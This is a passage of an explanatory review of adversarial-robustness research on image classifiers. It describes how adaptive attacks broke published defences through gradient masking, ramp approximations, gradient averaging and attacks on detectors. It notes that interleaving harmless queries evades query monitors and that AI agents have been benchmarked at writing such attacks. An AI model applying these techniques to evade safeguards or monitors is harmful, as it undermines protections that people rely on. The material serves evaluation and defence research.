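Photographs aren't labeled from a random table, so Prach and Lampert looked for milder signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They used networks whose output can't change by more than the input does. If the correct class leads by a large enough margin, no change within the budget can alter the prediction. The share of test images with such a lead is the certified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Their budget limited the Euclidean length of the change to 36/255, about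 a twelfth of what the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows.

They used principal component analysis to rank the 3,072 directions in which the images vary, from most variation to least, and trained networks on images that kept only some of those directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Certified on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
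| All | 100% | 94% | 62% | 93% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% | 89% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% | 65% |

Networks trained on the directions holding only 2% of the variance reached 85% clean accuracy but had almost no robustness, even on the training images. With the sixteen largest directions, networks could fit many training images robustly but generalized poorly to new ones. The last row combines the two sets of directions and comes closest to the toy task, with high clean accuracy and little robustness.

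But the second row shows that CIFAR-10 is much easier than the toy task. The first 512 directions give nearly the full clean and robust accuracy, so plenty of useful information lies outside the tiny directions. A robust learner can use it, even if 50,000 images are too few to learn it well.

Prach and Lampert then trained on parts of the dataset, keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains tailed off. But in the toy task, robust accuracy would stay near 50% until the examples covered a good share of the table. The gains from more data continued with up to a million generated images, although networks of a fixed size eventually gained less. Another group's model, trained with a million generated images and a carefully designed method, reached 78.1%.

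Even at a steady five points per doubling, each further gain takes twice as many images as the last. Simply storing examples and comparing new images with them would be impractical. Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least 10<sup>31</sup> images to bring a typical test image within a distance of about 1 of its nearest neighbour.

### What better training could gain

Prach and Lampert tested whether robust networks are too limited for the task by training without the usual random crops and flips for 3,000 passes through the data. One of their networks then had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for changes of length 1, seven times their usual budget, but it did much worse on new images. They also built a single design that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another, but no setting they tried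 was good at both.

Methods that only help a network fit its training images robustly can therefore add little more at this scale. Methods that help it generalise can still help, as dropout did. Dropout's gain of about four points on CIFAR-10 is no more than Prach and Lampert got from doubling the data once, though the comparison is rough because the budgets differ. Larger networks may also help once there are enough images to use their capacity.

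This favours the intrinsic hardness explanation, but only moderately, because the theorem about exponential data describes a much harder task than CIFAR-10. The experiments also show that clean accuracy is a poor target for the field, because networks can improve it by using patterns that an attacker can reverse. But researchers had already changed that target by 2017 with adversarial training, and they still lacked the data they needed.

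## Published defences that failed on re-evaluation, 2017 to 2020

Researchers proposed many defences besides adversarial training in these years, and several appeared to work much better. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams, all including Nicholas Carlini, re-tested 32 published defences. Thirty were weaker than their designers had reported, and most of those gave almost no protection. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

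### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect them instead, which would let a system refuse to answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors described in the first seven papers on this idea.

Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class called "adversarial" to a network for handwritten digits and retrained the network on altered digits with that label. When the attacker didn't know about the extra class, the network caught 98.5% of the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network directly, treating "adversarial" as one more class to avoid. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

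Gong and colleagues used a separate network as the detector, which caught 98% of altered digits. An attacker therefore had to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single function with eleven scores, one for each digit and one for "adversarial". The "adversarial" score was the highest exactly when the detector flagged the input. They attacked this function as if it were an ordinary network and again succeeded every time.

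Both are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence they test. Against such attacks, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Against an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors, six also did much worse than their designers had believed, simply because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack.

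### Gradient masking at ICLR 2018

Designers soon began to test their defences against PGD and other strong attacks. In his talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini estimates that most defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, gave half their space to evaluation. Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine ICLR 2018 defences whose designers reported robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven appeared robust because of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

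Thermometer encoding, a defence co-designed by Ian Goodfellow, was meant to stop small input changes from adding up across a nearly linear network. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros.

Raising a pixel value from 0.66 to 0.661 leaves its code unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either, and the gradient that PGD follows is zero. The same is true of almost every value in every picture. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, and the tester counts the picture as robust.

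The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, which is enough to push a value of 0.68 past the threshold at 0.7. If brightness values were spread evenly, an attacker could change the codes of more than half of them. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient.

The designers knew that plain PGD could not work, so they wrote their own attack on the encoded values. Against this attack, thermometer encoding had 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself and 80% when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a different method:

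1. Run the picture through the real defence, including the thresholds, and compute the loss.
2. When computing the gradient, replace each sudden jump with a ramp that rises steadily once the value passes the threshold.
3. Take a PGD step with this gradient, and repeat.

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone and from 80% to 30% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone reached 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The designers had trained the combined network against their own weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

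Their paper already reported that adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker who can see a network's weights should never do worse than one who can't, so the direct attack must have been missing adversarial examples.

Randomness can also mask gradients. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was unreliable for the next. They called an attack covering many more of these choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. In a third kind of masking, the defence runs so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. PixelDefend, which cleans a picture with an image generator before classifying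 it, has this problem. Its robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

### The 2019 guidelines

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned these lessons into a checklist. Goodfellow and Aleksander Mądry were among the authors, so the advice came from people who built defences as well as people who broke them. Their main recommendation is that researchers who finish a defence should switch sides and try as hard as they can to break it with adaptive attacks. Running standard attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences. Most of the remaining advice consists of checks that would expose a faulty attack:

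- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step.
- A larger budget should make the attack succeed more often, and an unlimited budget should make it succeed every time.
- Attacks that use the gradient should beat attacks that don't.
- Doubling the number of steps should not lower accuracy any further. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
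- A picture should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools half the pictures and another fools the other half, robust accuracy is 0%, even though each attack alone leaves it at 50%.

The guidelines also ask researchers to release their code and trained networks. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check in the guidelines, and that following the guidelines without thinking would probably do harm.

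### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then re-tested thirteen defences from the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They estimate that the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Ten of the thirteen papers included one, according to Carlini's blog post about the project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). All thirteen defences still fell well short of their reported robustness. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

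| Defence | Re-tested | Robust accuracy reported | Robust accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2018 | 46% | 47% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
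| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

(All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, except ensemble diversity, where the budget was 0.01.)

Carlini had expected to find that evaluations had undeniably improved. Researchers were now at least trying to break their own defences, but he found that the defences failed in basically the same way as before. The same few errors recur across the thirteen papers:

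- **Stopping too early.** The designers of ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, ran their main attacks for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one brought it to zero.
- **Attacking the wrong target.** Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although fooling the system requires only one of them to win. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive.
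- **Mishandling randomness.** Mixup inference blends each input with random pictures. Its designers averaged the results of several failed attacks, when they should have averaged the gradient at every step.
- **Masking the gradient.** In k-Winners, each layer keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the gradient jumps about unpredictably. The designers did this on purpose. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the picture was enough to break it.
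- **Explaining away impossible results.** The designers of error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every value by half the brightness range. Such an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing, which gets 10% right. They nevertheless cited the same graph as evidence against gradient masking.

The cause in that last case was accidental. The program passed its results through a series of logarithms and exponentials, and rounding errors probably ruined the gradient.

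### Careless testing or a hard problem?

Much of this supports the misdirected effort explanation. Four people broke thirteen defences in two months, which is less than three weeks of one person's time per defence. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. Reviewers at leading conferences had accepted all of these papers. Carlini blames a shortage of reviewers who know how to judge an attack, and points out that someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it.

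Reviewers also seem to have undervalued work on evaluation. Carlini recalls in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022) that a security conference rejected the paper that introduced the attack later used on the ten detectors. The reviewers found "no real insights" in the paper, which later became one of the most cited in computer security.

Only experts could find the flaws easily, though. The four people who ran the 2020 study were among the most experienced in the world at this work, and ten of the thirteen groups had tried to do the same and failed. Carlini says that proper evaluation is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning and not in security. Inadequate evaluation has also persisted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that defeated twelve defences for language models.

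The re-evaluations favour intrinsic hardness as the explanation for slow progress. Better testing would have kept the false results out of print, but it would not have made the defences work. Thermometer encoding failed even though Goodfellow, who helped develop it, understood adversarial examples as well as anyone. If good defences were common and only the tests were bad, re-testing some thirty different ideas should have uncovered several that worked. It confirmed only adversarial training, which researchers already knew about. Most of the defences that kept substantial robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020 included adversarial training, and none clearly improved on adversarial training alone.

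Bad tests can also hide a good idea. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying it. When Tramèr and colleagues removed this step from a network trained without adversarial examples, they could not get its robust accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network falls to about zero. Training on images with missing pixels had apparently made the network slightly robust. That modest result might have been worth pursuing, but the paper had reported 35% robust accuracy for the whole defence and attributed much of it to the wrong cause.

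On balance, the re-tests are strong evidence that poor evaluation wasted a great deal of work. They are much weaker evidence that it kept robust accuracy low, because careful testing mostly showed that the defences had no real robustness to build on.

### How much of the literature was lost?

The ICLR 2018 defences are the best basis for estimating the failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues re-tested every paper that met their criteria, whether or not it looked suspicious. Seven of the nine (78%) failed, but with so few papers, that result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

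The thirteen defences from 2020 don't narrow the range much. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas and left out any that seemed likely to fail for the same reason as another. Some, such as k-Winners, looked suspect from the start, while others looked strong. The team reported every defence they selected, including those that only partly failed, but the failure rate among these hand-picked ideas can't be taken as the rate among papers. The sample contains few ordinary variants of adversarial training, which are less likely to fail completely.

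Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, give a sense of how many published defences remain unchecked. They searched about 600,000 research papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose defences. By their count, later work had shown just over thirty published defences to be ineffective, or about 2% of the 1,652. They selected 211 papers with public code and clearly different methods, but could get only 46 of them to run after a few hours' work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions, so a failure to run does not show that a defence was bad, but it does make the defence harder to test.

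A reasonable guess is that between half and three quarters of the defences published in these years added little or no robustness. The figure could be lower if many of them were sound variants of adversarial training, but no existing sample can show whether they were. No sample can show what the same researchers would have achieved if they had known earlier that their defences didn't work.

### Re-testing by AI agents

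Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace attacks designed by hand. They completely broke two defences that AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, had only partly broken. But AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every defence. An AI agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents break defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark contains 51 programs from research papers and 24 tidier versions of known defences, written as course exercises.

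In March 2025 the best agent broke 11 of the 51 real programs, for at most a few dollars each. It never got as far as attacking most of the others, because it could not get 20 of them into a usable form and could not compute a gradient for another nine. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way around the problem, which is the skill the human re-tests had required.

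The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July an ensemble of agents had broken 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model it lists for real defences, broke 30% of them. Agents have become far more capable since, so these scores probably understate their current ability. In *Claudini*, a 2026 paper on attacks against language models, agents started from more than thirty published methods and invented new ones that worked better.

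At a few dollars per defence, a conference could have an agent attack every submitted defence before accepting the paper. A successful attack would show that the defence fails, and anyone could confirm this by checking the altered images. If the attack failed, that would be little evidence of robustness, as with PGD, because a different attack might still succeed.

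## Problem choice and publication incentives

Better testing would have exposed weak defences sooner, but it would not have shown whether resistance to tiny pixel changes was worth pursuing or why researchers kept publishing defences that failed. Critics blame the choice of problem and the rewards for publishing for the slow progress.

### What attackers can submit

In their 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to submit and looked for a real system that each kind might attack.

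| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Any input that carries the required content | Sending spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

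More than fifty defence papers assumed an attacker close to the one in the first row. Real attackers may prefer a subtle change, but if it fails they can usually make a bigger one or start from a different input. Many of these papers use the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier and works every time, and the car has to handle missing signs anyway.

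An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. Mądry and colleagues' network got 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, compared with 4.8% for a normally trained network, so this attacker would need about 8 tries instead of 21.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that security depends less on how common errors are than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, Mądry and colleagues' network is the better choice only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. Today's best robust model is a better choice than the same ordinary network when attacks make up more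 than about 2%.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its perturbation budget. When they let an attacker change the background freely as long as the digit stayed legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the network, typically within six tries and without any knowledge of the network. These attacks exceed the perturbation budget the network was trained for, so they don't refute its reported robustness, but they show that this robustness helps little against an attacker with more freedom.

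### Attackers who don't compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked at attacks in industry. They found that a commercial phishing detector had received a few adversarial web pages, none made with a published attack method, according to a summary by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. The senders had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. This evidence probably understates how often such attacks happen, because a subtle attack that worked might go unnoticed, but it suggests that cruder methods are usually enough.

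Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers assume attackers know too much. For example, a 2023 paper describes how a doctor or nurse could fool a program that flags improper access to patient records. The paper assumes the attacker has the program, and even its less informed attacker knows about 25,000 of the roughly 82,000 accesses logged in a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days a week would see about 140.

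They also argue that defences ignore the rest of the system. IBM's toolbox for testing robustness lists 31 defences against adversarial examples, and every one either changes the model or filters its inputs. Eykholt and colleagues instead tried monitoring the queries that users send. An attack usually refines one picture repeatedly, so its queries look nearly identical. In 87 to 94 of 100 trials on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, simple monitors that stored the last 50 queries caught the PGD attack before it succeeded. When the attacker sent 35 harmless pictures between attempts, one of these monitors still caught the attack in time in 75 trials. With more harmless pictures in between, the attack nearly always succeeded, but the attacker had to send many more queries.

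Monitoring helps only if the attacker has to experiment on the live system. An attacker with a copy of the model can prepare an adversarial image elsewhere and submit it once, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model can stop that.

The two critiques have opposite implications for hardness. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to study attackers with more freedom over the input, which makes the defender's problem harder. If researchers had switched in 2018 to attackers who may make any change that preserves the content, the new problem would have included the existing unsolved one. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to study attackers who know less, which makes the problem easier. Their results suggest that the field neglected some easy and useful protection, but the intrinsic hardness explanation also predicts that defences will improve when the attacker is much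 weaker.

### When a classifier ignores too much

Training a network to resist small changes to its input can also make it excessively invariant, so that it keeps its answer even when the correct answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

Suppose an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 into a 5 with a change of size 0.3. A network that resists every change up to 0.4 will still label the new picture a 3, which is wrong. If its designers lower the limit to 0.2, the network can recognize the 5, but it may be fooled by larger changes that leave the digit a 3, such as shifting the whole image by one pixel. No limit avoids both errors, because distances between pixel values don't match the differences people see. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure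 that does match is as hard as the classification task. Anyone with such a measure could label each picture by finding its nearest labelled example.

They tested this on MNIST with a budget of 0.4 of the brightness range, which is enough to fade a white stroke to light grey and draw new grey strokes on the black background. One of the researchers edited digits by hand within this limit to try to turn them into other digits, and 40 people took part in labelling the results. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people who labelled the digit agreed on a new label.

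The researchers then tested the edited digits on a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at the same budget. Its labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would not change from the original, which was no longer right for most of these digits.

On computer-generated examples that had changed people's answers at a budget of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for an adversarially trained network. Agreement fell as the training budget rose, and even training budgets below 0.1 did some harm. Tramèr and colleagues think this happens because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives a change of 0.4, although it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits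 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

So the field had probably set its target too high on MNIST, which many researchers considered nearly solved. CIFAR-10 is different because its usual budget is only 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Excessive invariance is unlikely to explain much of the slow progress on CIFAR-10, although people misread some attacked images even at 8/255.

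### The case for starting small

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow and colleagues intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best defences were trained directly on the score and did not seem to carry over.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the toy problem as a minimal requirement. They argue that if an invisible change alters a classifier's output, the classifier must be relying on something irrelevant to the task. They also argue that the methods extend to other changes. For example, an attacker who rotates a picture chooses an angle, and a defender can limit that angle much as they would limit a pixel value.

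The best argument for studying limited pixel changes is that the limit can be defined exactly, whereas nobody has a formula for whether two pictures show the same thing. A second network could judge that, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. With an exact limit, a defender can prove that no attack within it will succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. That would end the cycle in which researchers publish defences and others later break them. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the practical effect of this work is unclear, since companies deploy models that small changes can fool and few use certified defences.

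They also cite experiments in which resistance to small changes improved resistance to other kinds of change. These results can be consistent with Gilmer and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because some robustness can carry over without being enough to stop an attacker who draws lines across the picture.

Rando and colleagues argue more generally that if researchers can't solve a precisely defined problem, they have little hope of solving a vaguer one. They recommend that researchers make clear in each paper whether they aim to protect a real system or to advance scientific understanding. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly suggested presenting defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning, not to security. On that view, the problem was a reasonable choice, but it was a mistake to claim that solving it would protect real systems.

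### Counting attacks and defences

The other complaint is that the field rewards the wrong papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked for evidence in the papers that surveys cite:

1. Collect 16 surveys of topics in AI security.
2. Label each paper they cite as an attack or a defence, according to its main contribution. Start with the title and the survey's description, and read the abstract if those leave any doubt.
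3. Leave out benchmarks, other surveys and papers with no clear main contribution.
4. Count each remaining paper once, even if several surveys cite it.

This left 1,162 papers, of which 644 were attacks and 518 were defences. The balance varied widely between venues.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| All venues | 1.24 |
| Security venues | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 1.12 |
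| CVPR, a computer-vision conference | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack has to break only one model, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt. Attack papers can also make generous assumptions and still be published. For example, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on real cloud services worked less well than in earlier studies, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

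The overall ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which surveys are included. A survey of black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's workings, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. If a paper is counted once for each survey that cites it, the ratio for all 16 surveys is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the certified-robustness survey.

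Many of the surveys also cover other subjects, such as stealing a model or working out whose data it was trained on. Zhang added 21 more surveys, and the average ratio was 2.15 among the 15 that allowed a comparison. Only three of those 15 were about adversarial examples, and their ratios ranged from 0.60 to 3.57.

Zhang doubts that the imbalance arose because a young field needs to find out how systems fail before it can protect them, since the gap opened around 2016 and widened as the field matured. (It appears to narrow after 2022, but probably only because surveys take time to cite recent work.) Zhang partly accepts another explanation, that good defences exist but nobody has done the engineering needed to use them, and adds that companies often keep their defences secret, so the published record may undercount them.

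The imbalance could also arise because defences are harder to get right. If attacks succeed more often than defences, equal effort on both will produce more publishable attacks. The contrast between security and AI venues is better evidence of incentives, because the difficulty of building a defence doesn't depend on where it is submitted. But researchers choose where to submit, and specialists in attacks may prefer security conferences.

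### Too many defences or too few?

Critics of the field's incentives disagree about what went wrong. Carlini complains that conferences published too many weak defences, which calls for stricter reviewing. Zhang, like Eykholt and colleagues, thinks too few researchers work on good defences, partly because reviewers are already too strict. According to Eykholt and colleagues, so many defences have failed that reviewers now suspect poor testing even without evidence of it. Authors rarely have time to run enough extra tests before the decision, so their paper is likely to be rejected, and they have little reason to try again.

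Zhang's counts support the complaint that defence papers are scarce at security and computer-vision conferences, but not at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which published most of the defences that later failed on re-evaluation. NeurIPS had about 122 defence papers for every 100 attack papers. The 1,652 apparent defence papers that Carlini and colleagues found also suggest no general shortage of attempts. The counts don't measure the quality of those attempts, but the re-tests suggest that many were weak. For small perturbations, then, the evidence favours the complaint that there are too many weak defences.

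Both complaints could be true, but of different periods. Lax reviewing may have let many weak defences through, and their failures may then have made reviewers suspicious of good ones. Testing this would require records of papers that conferences rejected, which Zhang's method can't capture.

In a 2019 keynote talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed judging progress by how much researchers learn rather than by how much robustness they gain. By that standard, the defences broken between 2016 and 2018 had some value, because researchers learned something new from each round, such as how to recognise gradient masking. His slide has only question marks for 2019. The thirteen defences re-tested in 2020 mostly repeated old mistakes, so researchers learned much less from them.

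### Image generation under the same incentives

In his talks, Carlini also compares progress on robustness with progress in image generation, which was much faster. His 2019 talk starts with generative adversarial networks, which were introduced in 2014. In these, one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Within three years, their output had gone from small, blurry images to realistic portraits. Carlini called the results of six years of work on robustness "less impressive". In his 2022 talk, he showed a generated picture of a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square, and summed up progress on robustness with a sad face.

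Publication incentives can't explain much of this difference, because researchers in both areas submitted to the same conferences and faced much the same pressure to publish often. Some worked in both areas. In 2014, for example, Goodfellow was the lead author of both the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks and the paper that explained adversarial examples by near-linearity.

The same incentives may still have done more damage in robustness research than in image generation, because weak results are harder to spot. A useless defence looks like a good one until somebody finds the right attack, while anyone can see that a generated face has three eyes. Image generation also has an easier standard to meet. A program that draws nine good pictures out of ten is useful, but an attacker can exploit a classifier that fails on one input in ten. Both differences come from the problem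 itself, so changing the incentives would not remove them.

Commercial incentives differed more. Companies can sell generated pictures, but they have had little reason to pay for resistance to tiny pixel changes, since they deploy vulnerable models anyway. Stronger demand would probably have brought more money and computing power to robustness research. Weak demand may therefore explain part of the gap in progress, though this is a separate complaint from the one about shallow papers.

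Robustness research has also depended on progress in image generation. In the 2022 talk, Carlini said the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet. In his slides, he jokingly compared six years of work on robust networks with a single diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also depended on generated images. Some progress on robustness therefore required tools that other researchers were building for other reasons, and better incentives within the field would probably not have produced those tools sooner.

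## The CIFAR-10 benchmark after evaluation was standardised

In 2020 researchers gained a strong attack that needed no tuning and a public leaderboard that scored every entry with it. Progress then slowed. If weak testing had been the main obstacle, progress should have sped up, because everyone could now see which ideas worked.

### One test for every defence

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published that year, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD. One tries to raise the usual training loss, and the other tries to raise a ratio of differences between class scores, so that scaling up all of a network's scores no longer masks its gradient. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those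 that help.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2021). They run AutoAttack on the submitted networks themselves and invite outsiders to try other attacks. Each entry shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop is one of the warning signs in the 2019 guidelines. A test of k-Winners, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, led to this warning. The designers of k-Winners had reported 52.4% robust accuracy for the network tested. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, with Square Attack responsible for more than ten points of the drop. Thirty runs of Square Attack lowered it to 7.4%.

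Three kinds of defence can't enter:

- **Classifiers with a zero gradient**, such as thermometer encoding, which would defeat most of AutoAttack.
- **Classifiers that make random choices.** Their answer to the same picture can change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before answering.** Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

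Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but keep them because such defences often only make attacks harder to compute, and no standard test works across all of them. Later results mostly support this reasoning. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares defences that clean each picture with an image generator before classifying it, usually with random noise and many steps of computation. One scores 79.10% under AutoAttack, higher than anything on the leaderboard, but only 48.83% under PGD. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, so it should never be the easier test, and the defence's true accuracy under attack can't be above 48.83%.

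For the networks that do qualify, AutoAttack is hard to improve on. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that seventeen attacks together lowered the scores of leading CIFAR-10 models by only 0.1 to 1 point.

### The record from 2018 to 2026

The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the best CIFAR-10 model is an AutoAttack score, which a later attack reduced to 73.10%. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operator to a finished network to remove small deviations of its internal values from their averages. The designers had tried their own adaptive attack on a small network and still found a clear gain. The later attack, whose result RobustBench now lists, replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding. The same network without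 the operator scores 73.71% and ranks first, so the operator added nothing. (The captions of Bunzel's charts put the top robust accuracy at 64%, which can't be right either, because seventeen models on the leaderboard score higher.) The operator also failed on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench shows its score falling from 44.78% to 42.25% and ranks a 2023 network first.

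With that correction, these are the best CIFAR-10 results by year of publication, all at the usual budget:

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Layers in the network | Extra training images | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 34 | None | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 28 | Web photographs | Images without labels |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 70 | Outside photographs | Larger network, better training settings |
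| 2021 | 66.6% | 70 | Outside photographs | Better ways of varying the training images |
| 2022 | No new record | | | |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 70 | 50 million generated | Better image generator |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 94 | 300 million generated | More images, larger network |
| 2025–2026 | No new record | | | |

The leaderboard dates from October 2020, the same month as the 65.9% result. The record rose by 22 points between 2018 and that month, and by 8 points in the six years since. Part of that slowdown is to be expected, because the easiest gains usually come first. But progress also slowed relative to the room left for improvement, as the share of images an attacker could exploit fell by 39% in the first period and by 23% in the second.

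Bad tests also did little to mislead the researchers who set the early records. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% in 2019, and AutoAttack later measured 59.5%, the figure on the leaderboard. The common test exposed many useless defences, some of which now score less than 1% on the leaderboard, but no undervalued idea rose to the top. In 2021 Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, and the records since then have also used variants of it.

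### More images or better ideas?

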